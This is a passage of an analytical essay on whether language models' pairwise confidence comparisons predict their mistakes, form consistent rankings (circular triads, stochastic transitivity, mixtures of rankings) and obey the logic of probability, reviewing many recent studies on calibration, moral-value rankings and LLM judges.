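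AUROC isolates the ordering better. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Repeated scoring (self-consistency) did better than comparisons for GPT-4 (0.730 against 0.719), GPT-4o (0.774 against 0.763) and Sonnet (0.726 against 0.713). Comparisons were slightly ahead for Gemini and far ahead for Llama (0.856 against 0.774). The evidence that comparisons order answers better than repeated scoring therefore rests largely on Llama. The evidence that they order answers better than a single direct score is much stronger, since comparisons had the higher AUROC for all five models.

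Using more comparisons increased their advantage over self-consistency, though with GPT-4o the advantage stopped growing at 10 calls per question. With Llama, it grew from 2.2 points with 5 calls to 4.9 points with 15.

### Written reasoning and hidden answers

Asking GPT-4o to say which answer it was more confident in and explain why lowered its average from 87.2% to 86.8%. The explanations did harm when the model made up evidence and became confident in both answers.

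In another test, GPT-4o saw the two questions without its answers and had to answer "Which question is more difficult?" Its average fell to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below direct scoring with the answers in view. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that seeing its own answers makes the model's comparisons significantly better. That is plausible, but the test also changed the wording of the prompt. The new wording doesn't specify for whom the question is difficult, and a question that most people find hard may be easy for GPT-4o.

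There is good reason to expect some loss anyway, because a judgment of a question's difficulty alone can't show which attempt went wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular answer is correct from the chance that the model will answer the question correctly when sampled again. If a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts, the best forecast before seeing an answer is 0.6. Once there is an answer, someone who could tell whether it was right would assign it 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues found that, among questions on which one sampled answer was wrong, the models' success rates ranged from 0 to 1.

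Hiding the answers may still improve calibration. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* proposes asking for confidence without an answer for this purpose. If a model overrates whatever it has just written, its scores will be too high on average, as the title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests. Raising every score by the same amount would not change their order, so it still makes sense to show the answers when only the order matters.

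### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models behind these results, and there appears to be no published test of the method on the frontier models of 2026. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reused the method on six models, including GPT-4o, with questions about 37 programming languages. It looked for overconfidence by subtracting a model's accuracy in each language from its average rescaled score. The difference is hard to interpret because a rescaled score of 0.8 reflects only where a question falls between the lowest and highest scores in the set. It also doesn't show whether comparisons predict mistakes better than direct scores do.

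Direct scoring has improved in at least some models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and scored 0.103. If it had stated 0.76 every time, it would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.182. The older Claude Sonnet 4 was right 58% of the time and scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating 0.58.

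The improvement is uneven. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics questions was only 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.943 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one set of tasks and 0.703 on another. Comparisons could still add information where direct scores are weak, but the alternative of repeated sampling may now take less computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining just two samples with stated confidence brought much larger gains than having the model reread and judge its reasoning.

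Shrivastava and colleagues attributed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small gain from comparisons to its good absolute judgments. If that explanation is right, the gain should be even smaller for models that make better absolute judgments, but nobody seems to have checked.

### A task where comparisons did worse

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method in *Always Tell Me The Odds* and found that direct scoring beat it. The models had to estimate how likely a statement was, given a short description. For example, if a man is standing in the doorway of a building, how likely is it that he is walking into a room? They used only cases where the description neither proved the statement nor ruled it out, and measured success by how well the models' ranking matched human ratings.

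Two open models compared pairs of these cases. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the program recorded a draw unless the model picked the same case both times. TrueSkill then turned the results into a ranking, which had a correlation with human ratings of 0.642 for one model and 0.699 for the other. The correlations were higher, at 0.687 and 0.741, when the same models stated a probability for each case.

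Wang and colleagues blame the noise in comparing unrelated passages. To decide whether the man is likelier to be walking into a room than some children are to be splashing in a pool, a model has to process both scenes. That takes about as much reasoning as scoring each of them, so comparing them isn't easier. The final calculation may also have contributed, because it ranked cases by TrueSkill's estimate of their position divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. A case could therefore move up or down just because its position was more or less certain.

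This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two experiments tested different things. Shrivastava and colleagues asked models about their own answers and checked those answers against the truth. Wang and colleagues asked about scenes and checked the replies against human opinion, so a model could disagree with that opinion and still be right. But their result counts against any general rule that models are better at comparing than at scoring.

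Comparisons may work best when the two items have a lot in common. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tested small Llama models and found that choosing between paired options worked better than judging each option separately, sampling repeatedly or stating scores. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees* describes an older study of 658 reading questions, in which ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons of difficulty correlated with the questions' difficulty at 0.404, against 0.183 for absolute ratings. All of those items were of the same kind. But Shrivastava and colleagues also drew each pair from a single dataset, and comparisons still did worse than self-consistency on most of the commonsense questions, so similarity alone can't explain when comparisons work better.

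Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's comparisons became more accurate, and its choices less uncertain, as the gap between the human ratings grew. This fits the idea that bias mainly reverses close comparisons.

### Confidence that models share

A model's confidence comparisons could predict its mistakes without reflecting anything particular to that model. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a model that could identify them would be less confident in the answers it was more likely to get wrong.

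Moran and Whiting (2026) examined this possibility in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six collections, before the models tried to answer. The yes-or-no responses are hard to compare directly, because one model might say yes to 70% of the questions and another to 30%, even if they agreed completely about which questions were harder. They therefore treated each yes as a sign that a hidden level of confidence had passed that model's own threshold, and estimated how closely the hidden levels matched across models.

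On factual questions, a single shared scale explained much of the variation. The models ranked the questions by difficulty in largely the same order and differed mainly in their thresholds. On mathematics and scientific coding, the pattern was less clear, and the statistical assumptions didn't fit well.

They then looked at cases where two models disagreed about whether they could answer the same question. If the models' answers reflected their own strengths, the one that said yes should usually have done better. On a measure where 1 means the more confident model always did better and 0 means no relationship, the average was 0.037 on one set of factual questions and 0.025 on one set of hard mathematics problems. Even this small effect disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. One other mathematics collection was an exception, but some models were solving those problems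 when asked whether they could, so they were reporting the result of an attempt. The effect there was not significant when both models in a pair had training in this kind of reasoning.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports more favourable evidence that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and use it to make decisions. The two findings are compatible, because a model could make sensible decisions using a sense of difficulty that it shares with other models.

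Moran and Whiting's result is most relevant to the version of the comparison test in which GPT-4o couldn't see its answers, because their models hadn't answered yet and so couldn't use information from their answers. Having a different model compare GPT-4o's answers would be a better check on the main method. If that model's comparisons predicted GPT-4o's mistakes equally well, the method's success would not be evidence that GPT-4o has special access to its own state.

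A shared scale would not show that the models lack credences. Two people who read the same newspaper may have nearly the same credences about an election, but each still has their own. Models that learn from much the same text could likewise each have their own, similar credences.

### Does better prediction make comparisons more basic?

Even if comparisons predicted mistakes better than stated numbers in every model, a comparativist couldn't conclude from this that the comparisons are the real attitudes and the numbers merely a poor summary of them.

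A model might have precise credences of 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 in four of its answers but always round to the nearest tenth when it states them. It would then report 0.9 for all four. If its comparisons drew on the unrounded credences, they would put the answers in the right order and predict mistakes better than the reports do. But the credences would still be basic, since they would produce both the comparisons and the reports. Someone who thinks degrees of confidence are basic should therefore expect comparisons to succeed if models are bad at stating numbers.

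Some evidence suggests that models lose information when they state their confidence as a number. In preliminary experiments, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that confidence calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers was better calibrated than stated confidence. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which treated any reply without a readable answer and number as a wrong answer given with full confidence. Token probabilities are also not necessarily credences. But the finding is consistent with the model having an internal graded quantity that the stated number captures badly.

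The Bradley-Terry model doesn't support comparativism either. Its formula assigns each question a numerical strength and derives the chance of each comparison from those strengths. Someone who took the formula literally as a description of the mind would be treating the numbers as more basic than the comparisons. Treating the strengths as a convenient summary of the comparisons is safer, but then a good fit isn't evidence about which is more basic.

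Predictive success is also the wrong test of what a model's confidence consists in, because things other than its confidence can predict whether it is right. In six of the seven cases that Moran and Whiting examined, the average yes-or-no judgment of all the models was a better predictor of whether a model would be right than that model's own repeated judgments were. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 for the group and 0.630 for GPT-4o itself, but GPT-4o's confidence doesn't consist in the opinions of the other models. In one case, a simple statistical formula did even better. It used surface features of the question and of the model's written reasoning, such as the number of hedging words, and confidence doesn't consist in these either. On legal questions, the formula reached 0.788, where Gemini Flash's own judgments reached 0.474.

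A perfect measure of confidence could do badly on these tests. If a model is surer that Sydney is the capital of Australia than that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, an accurate ranking of its confidence puts a false answer above a true one, which lowers its score. The title finding of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to the same gap between how firmly a model holds an answer and whether the answer is right. Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to help users catch mistakes, so correctness was the right standard for them. Finding out what a model's credences are, or whether it has any, requires evidence about what the model does with its confidence, such as when it declines to answer or checks its work. Even then, if Goodman is right about the everyday word "confident", the comparisons may track something other than credence.

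Inferring that whatever predicts better is more basic also gives absurd results. For Llama 3.1 405B, comparisons did better than both kinds of numerical scoring on college chemistry, while self-consistency did better than comparisons on everyday commonsense questions. Llama's comparisons would then be more basic than its numbers when it answers chemistry questions, but less basic when it answers commonsense questions.

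## Do a model's comparisons form a single consistent ranking?

Bradley-Terry scores can hide loops in a model's pairwise judgments, so testing for consistency requires checking the judgments themselves.

The simplest test is to swap the order of the two items. Suppose a user asks a model whether it is more confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and it picks Canberra with a probability of 0.8. When she mentions the Danube first, that probability falls to 0.4. The claims are the same, so the difference must come from their position. The average is 0.6, which favours Canberra, even though the model's more likely answer depends on which claim comes first.

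One can also repeat a question word for word, but how often the answer changes depends on the temperature. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1 will often change its answer. At a temperature of 0.1, that 0.6 becomes about 0.98, and the model will nearly always repeat itself, although its preference for A is no stronger.

Transitivity, the third test, requires at least three items. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) describes two imaginary judges. One shuffles the items before each run and answers every question according to that order, so its answers are transitive within a run but unrelated to those of the next run. The other gives the same intransitive loops in every run.

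### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is three items ranked in a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A. If every pair of items has been compared, any longer loop includes three items that form a circular triad. For example, a loop of four might have A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A. Then A, B and C form a circular triad if C is above A, and A, C and D form one if A is above C.

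In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a measure of a judge's reliability based on these triads. One can count them without inspecting each triad. In an orderly triad, one item beats both of the others. In a circular triad, each item beats one. An item with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triads, so adding up these numbers gives the orderly triads, and the rest are circular:

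circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Suppose a model compares its confidence in five answers, and they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Five items make 10 triads. The orderly ones number 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, so 3 are circular. The most there could be is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, which is 5 for five items. The coefficient of consistency is

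ζ = 1 − (circular triads / largest possible number) = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

A coefficient of 1 means no loops, and 0 means as many as possible.

A coefficient of 0.4 is slightly worse than chance here. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so coin flips would make a quarter of all triads circular on average. For five items, that is 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. As the number of items grows, the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards a quarter, so coin flips give a coefficient close to 0. Coefficients for 5 items and for 500 are therefore not directly comparable.

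The number of circular triads also depends on which comparisons are wrong. If ten answers form a perfect ranking, reversing the comparison between two neighbours produces another perfect ranking, with no circular triads, while reversing the comparison between the top and bottom answers creates eight. The coefficient therefore detects errors between distant answers well, but it can miss errors between close ones, where a model is most likely to make them.

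### Random error or a real loop?

A model can have a consistent ranking and still produce circular triads in a single run. Suppose a model picks its answer about the capital over its answer about the Danube 80% of the time, and its answer about the Danube over its answer about the date of a treaty 80% of the time. If its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, it picks the capital over the treaty about 94% of the time. Its ranking is clear, but asking for each of the three comparisons once will produce a loop about 7.5% of the time.

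To separate error from real intransitivity, researchers use choice probabilities, where p(A, B) is the probability that the model picks A over B. They estimate these by asking each question many times, or read them from the model's token probabilities. Three conditions on these probabilities correspond to three ideas of what the model is doing.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, so is p(A, C). It holds when the model's majority answers form a ranking.

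Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as high as the higher of p(A, B) and p(B, C). It holds if the model has one score for each item, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the item with the higher total. The score gap between A and C is then at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, so noise should reverse it no more often. Bradley-Terry is one statistical model of this kind.

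The last idea is that the model has several rankings and draws one of them afresh for each question. Suppose it uses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. The majority answers form a loop although none of the rankings does, as can happen when voters with consistent preferences vote on pairs of candidates. But mixtures of rankings still obey a rule. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, and it follows that

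p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

With three items, applying this rule in every order is a complete test. With more than five, there are further conditions.

| p(A, B) | p(B, C) | p(A, C) | Majority answers form a ranking | Could be one score plus noise | Could be a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | yes |
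| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | no | no |

Neither noise, a mixture, nor a fixed bias for each claim can explain the loop in the bottom row. Any bias that explains it would have to depend on which two claims are being compared. For example, a model might rely on familiarity when it compares two geographical claims, and on the amount of detail when it compares a geographical claim with a historical one.

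### Triage

Most of the evidence on whether models pass these tests concerns priority, preference or quality rather than confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues mention circular cases among the confidence comparisons they collected, but do not give a rate in the main text. The results below therefore show how models behave when they compare things in pairs, but rates for confidence could be higher or lower.

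Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open models to rank people for scarce help. The models judged which of two households that had applied for homeless services in St. Louis was more likely to need such services again within two years, and which of two emergency patients should be seen first. Each run covered about 40% of the possible pairs, at a temperature of 0.1, and a program turned the answers into a ranking. A second run used a different random sample of pairs.

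They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each cell gives the coefficient of consistency, then τ.

| | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| 561 young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
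| 500 emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

These coefficients mean that between 2% and 5% of triads were circular, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. Each model's comparisons therefore formed an approximate ranking, though no model was perfectly consistent.

Pokharel and colleagues emphasise that the model with the fewest loops did not have the most stable rankings. Llama had the highest coefficient throughout, and Qwen had the highest τ. Qwen's lead over Llama in τ is substantial for families, but it is only 0.002 for young people and emergency patients, which is too small to be much evidence of a difference.

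A high τ also doesn't show that a model gives the same answer each time it sees the same comparison. Each emergency patient took part in about 200 comparisons per run, so a lot of error in individual answers could average out in the final ranking.

They also conclude that the models' errors don't behave as Bradley-Terry predicts, because in the real data the share of circular triads stayed about the same when they went from small random subsets of people to the whole group. But that result is compatible with Bradley-Terry noise. Their version of the model predicts that the share falls towards zero because it assumes that items are evenly spaced and every new item extends the scale, so larger sets contain more pairs that are easy to tell apart. Adding people from the same population crowds the scale instead. Random subsets would also show a steady share whatever produced the answers, because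 every triad is equally likely to end up in a subset.

The answers were more consistent when the researchers asked for a short explanation with each decision than when they asked for the decision alone. Occasionally the explanation supported the opposite choice, so the researchers used another model to work out which answer was meant.

### Moral values

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five larger models without written reasoning: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models read pairs of one-sentence stories, each about someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. They had to answer "1" or "2" to say which story was morally worse. Each set of answers covered all 21 pairs of principles. The stories were grouped into six levels of severity,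 and each pair was shown in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all.

The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so random sampling could not create loops. The majority answers formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, or 60%. If coin flips had decided every pair, only 0.24% of sets would have formed one, because only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible combinations of answers are rankings. The models were therefore much more consistent than chance, but in the other 24 sets no single ranking fitted even their majority answers. GPT-5.2 did best, with rankings in 10 of its 12 sets.

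A stricter test required the model to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. Only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. A model can fail this test without contradicting itself. DeepSeek's majority answers formed a ranking in 9 sets, but it passed the strict test in none, possibly because many of the choices were close.

Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. This is less serious than it sounds, because a model that is nearly certain can break the mixture rule slightly. For example, if its probabilities are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.97 for A over C, the first two minus the third come to 1.01, just above the limit of 1, although the model clearly ranks A first, B second and C third.

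The swap test gave the most troubling results. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the loops in 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a group of stories. In one group, Grok ranked a violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles moved too. Position bias can produce such a reversal without creating any loops. If the prompts present every pair in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce the list as a perfect ranking, and swapping every pair will reverse that ranking. It is unknown whether this happened with Grok, but the possibility makes transitivity in one order weak evidence of a ranking based on content.

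When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, the averages for four of the five models formed a single ranking and also fitted a mixture of rankings. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. None of Gemini's 12 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but its averages did.

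Suppose a model ranks A over B, B over C and C over A in one set of comparisons, and the reverse in another. The average for every pair is 1/2, which is compatible with a three-way tie. Averaging over the two orders of presentation is a standard way to remove position bias, as in the Canberra example, but the averages may not match any of the model's actual responses.

### Several rankings in one model

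A model's answers might contain loops because the model draws on several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs, and the researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

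They first measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For each triad of items A, B and C, they calculated how far the probability of picking A over C fell short of the higher of two other probabilities, that of picking A over B and that of picking B over C. They compared the average shortfall with what sampling error would produce if the model had one score per item. The observed shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task, and the excess remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

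Some effects were tiny. The typical excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, compared with 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Failing this test also doesn't rule out a single ranking. The second row of the table of probabilities above fails it, although its majority answers are in perfect order. A model could have a single ranking even if some pairs are harder for it to compare than others, regardless of how far apart they are. But some comparisons did form loops. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

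Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, weight and share of answers that are coin flips. They fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the answers for the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the biggest improvements on half-lives and the runaway car.

The factual tasks are the most relevant to confidence, since we might expect a model to be consistent about facts even if its preferences among jokes are unstable. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about population were best described by about three rankings of the 50 cities. Denver came 41st in the main ranking but third in the other two, which had a combined weight of 41%. The inconsistency therefore concerned particular cities rather than being spread evenly over the list, as though the model had conflicting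 information about Denver.

Extra rankings can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma 3 12B's answers about half-lives violated strong stochastic transitivity about twice as badly as GPT-OSS 20B's (an excess of 0.041 against 0.019), yet the fitted model gave GPT-OSS two rankings and Gemma only one. The fitted model also ignored the wording and order of the questions, so some of its rankings may reflect how a question was put. Predicting better than a single ranking is also a modest achievement. The fitted model's Bradley-Terry scores and coin flips are themselves equivalent to mixtures of rankings, so it could not exactly fit the 47 sets of moral choices that broke the mixture conditions.

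If a model drew on several confidence orderings, a comparativist would have to decide which of them make up its credences. She could say that the model has several sets of credences. Or she could count only the comparisons on which all the orderings agree, which would leave a single ordering with many pairs of claims unranked.

### Judging the quality of writing

Developers often use language models to judge other models' writing, so there is more evidence about loops in these judgments. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles and replies in conversations, on qualities such as coherence. They asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove position bias. The rate of circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, varied greatly between models and was generally higher for replies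 than for summaries.

The average rate reported for how engaging the replies were is 0.44. This can't be a plain rate of circular triads, because each conversation had six replies, and six items have at most 8 circular triads out of 20, or 0.40. The figure may also include conflicts between the two orders.

Models with fewer loops tended to be better judges. From the comparisons alone, Qian and colleagues estimated how sharply each model distinguished good writing from bad. This estimate correlated at 0.90 or higher with freedom from loops, and at about 0.7 with the model's agreement with human ratings. The sample was only eight models, and a judge can be consistent without judging well, for example by always preferring the longer text. Still, the result suggests that some loops occur because models have trouble telling good writing from bad, which would also matter for confidence.

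### Scores cannot form loops

Researchers can avoid circular triads by asking a model for one confidence score at a time, because ranking answers by a single number never produces loops. This would hold even if the model scored a hundred answers at random. Rankings based on token probabilities, on the assent probabilities that Hofweber and colleagues use, or on a probe that reads one number per statement from a model's internal activity can't contain loops either. All these rankings are transitive by construction, so their transitivity is no evidence that the model has a confidence ordering.

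One can still test whether the scores stay the same when the question is repeated, and whether they agree with direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested for agreement by having models score responses to user requests from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They counted a conflict when the response with the higher score failed to win, or when one of two responses with equal scores won. They also looked for failures of transitivity in sets of four responses, then tried methods intended to reduce both problems.

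| | Score conflicts, usual method | Score conflicts, finer scores | Sets of four with a failure, usual method | Sets of four with a failure, combined probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Ties on the coarse scale account for some of the conflicts. Using a 100-point scale and averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the conflicts, but scores and comparisons still disagreed on between 15% and 29% of pairs, so rounding isn't the only cause. If the same is true of confidence, asking a model for numbers and asking it for comparisons will sometimes give different orderings, and researchers will need a reason to regard one of them as the model's own.

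The transitivity rates are the shares of whole sets with at least one failure. A set of four contains four triads, so these rates are higher than the rates per triad. They also include failures that aren't loops. Most of them involved ties, where a model rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C.

People do this too. A traveller may be unable to tell a 20.0-kilo suitcase from a 20.4-kilo one, or the 20.4-kilo one from a 20.8-kilo one, but notice the difference between the lightest and the heaviest. Her ties are not transitive, although each suitcase has a definite weight and she never ranks them in a loop. Such failures are therefore stronger evidence against exact equality in a model's confidence than against a ranking.

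The usual method asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie if the answers conflict, so position bias may have produced many of the ties, even between responses that the model can tell apart. The improved method adds up the probabilities of each result over both orders and picks the result with the highest total. This removed most of the failures, but partly by replacing ties with winners.

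### What forced choices hide

Most of these experiments made the models choose one option from each pair. Wasson and colleagues told the models to respond with only a number. Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. That figure is low mainly because of the instruction, so it doesn't show that Gemini had a view about every pair.

If a model has no confidence ranking for a set of claims, forcing it to choose between them can make it look more or less consistent than it is. If its choices are effectively random, about a quarter of the triads will be circular, and an incomplete ranking will look like an inconsistent one. If it instead follows a simple rule, such as picking the longer claim, its choices will form a perfectly consistent ranking that has nothing to do with confidence, and swapping the order of the claims won't reveal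 the rule.

Slightly changing one of two claims can help show whether a model is equally confident in both or has no view about how they compare. This is a better test than offering "equally confident" and "no view" as separate replies, which would help but which a model might use interchangeably. Take Konek's example of the metals, and suppose a model declines to choose between "copper will cost more than £2 a pound" and "nickel will cost more than £3". If it is equally confident in both, lowering the copper price to £1.90 should lead it to choose copper, because the new claim is easier to satisfy. If it has no view about how the two compare, it should still decline to choose. The change must be large enough to affect the model's confidence, so a researcher would try a series of prices. An equally confident model should choose copper at the first price that makes a difference, while a model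 with no view should keep declining over a range of such prices.

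## Do a model's comparisons respect the logic of probability?

Suppose a model is more confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia than that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and more confident about the Danube than about the date of a treaty. This ranking contains no loop, and some probability function fits it. Some probability function would also fit any other order of the three claims, because they are logically independent, meaning that any combination of true and false among them is possible. We can pick any three probabilities in the right order, such as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and multiply to get the probability of each combination. For example, all three claims are true with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252. The same method works for a hundred logically independent claims.

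Scott's axiom adds no further test here. It concerns pairs of lists that contain the same number of truths in every world. In the world where only the claim about Canberra is true, that number is how often the claim appears in each list, so it must appear equally often in both. The same goes for every other claim, so the two lists contain the same claims in a different order, and the model's comparisons can violate the axiom only by forming a loop. Comparisons between answers to unrelated quiz questions, like the ones Shrivastava and colleagues collected, can therefore reveal loops but can't test quasi-additivity or anything else in the logic of probability.

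### Claims that constrain each other

A real test needs logically related claims. Suppose a model is unsure where and when a certain treaty was signed, and consider the claims "it was signed in Paris" and "it was signed in summer".

The simplest rule is that a model should not be more confident in a conjunction, such as "Paris and summer", than in one of its parts, such as "Paris", because the conjunction entails each part.

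Quasi-additivity gives a less obvious rule. The claims "Paris" and "summer" share one case, "Paris and summer". "Paris" also covers "Paris but not summer", and "summer" also covers "summer but not Paris". Because the shared case counts equally towards both claims, the model should be more confident in "Paris" than in "summer" exactly when it is more confident in "Paris but not summer" than in "summer but not Paris".

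The rule for negations follows in the same way. A model that is more confident in "Paris" than in "summer" should be more confident in "not in summer" than in "not in Paris". The two negations share the case where neither claim is true. Removing that case leaves "Paris but not summer" from the first and "summer but not Paris" from the second.

Ibeling and colleagues mention the view that quasi-additivity is the "hard core for the logic of uncertain reasoning". A model can violate quasi-additivity and still have a transitive ranking, so a low rate of circular triads doesn't guarantee that the model satisfies quasi-additivity.

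### Recognising a valid inference

The largest recent test of comparative language is *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026), a benchmark of 14,320 short questions using words such as "probably", "might" and "at least as likely as". A typical question states that Ashwin is at least as likely as Savir to be at a party and that Savir will probably be there, then asks whether Ashwin will probably be there. The questions cover 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. The table gives the accuracy on eight of these patterns, averaged over 29 models. Guessing would score 50%.

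| Inference | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probably A, so possibly A | yes | 74.3% |
| Probably "A and B", so probably A | yes | 69.5% |
| B is at least as likely as A, and probably A, so probably B | yes | 67.4% |
| B is at least as likely as A, and A is at least as likely as not, so B is at least as likely as not | yes | 60.4% |
| Probably A, so probably "A or B" | yes | 57.4% |
| If A then B, so B is at least as likely as A | yes | 54.0% |
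| Possibly A, so probably A | no | 44.7% |
| Probably A, and probably B, so probably "A and B" | no | 42.8% |

Many models favoured one answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 54.8% of the questions right by nearly always saying yes. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right, and took the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5 on this measure. Gemma 4 31B did best with 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

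These scores probably understate what the strongest models can do. Gemma 4 31B got about 98% of the ordinary questions right, for both valid and invalid inferences. Its score is low because it got only 37% right on negated questions about invalid inferences, and the benchmark's answers to some of those are debatable. For example, the premise that Savir might be at the party leaves open whether he probably will be. But when asked "Is it false that he will probably be there?", a model is marked correct only if it says yes.

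One version of the last inference in the table has a similar problem. Its premises are that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the model is supposed to deny that he will probably do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied this 56% of the time, compared with 96% when the premises were about two people attending a party. But if the presentation is at the event, Savir can't give it without attending, so doing both is exactly as likely as giving the presentation, and the inference is sound.

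That explanation doesn't apply to the weaker models, since 19 of the 29 failed to beat chance even on the ordinary questions. All the models answered directly, without written reasoning where the settings allowed it to be turned off, so they might do better if they reasoned first.

A comparativist also needs to know whether a model's own comparisons obey the rules of probability. The benchmark tests whether the model can recognise that a conclusion follows from premises about strangers at a party, and the model has no view of its own about Savir. A model can do either without the other, as people can. People who can state the conjunction rule are still tempted to rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", and someone who has never heard of the rule might never break it.

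### Ranking a conjunction above its part

The classic Linda problem is a poor test of whether a model's comparisons obey the conjunction rule, because the problem and its solution are widely available online. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles with small edits that made the answers obvious. Leading models of the time did well on the originals but often failed the easy versions. OpenAI's o1, for instance, answered the classic Linda problem instead of the altered one in the prompt. Every model did better when the easy puzzles had a new setting and vocabulary, so memory of the originals caused at least some of the failures.

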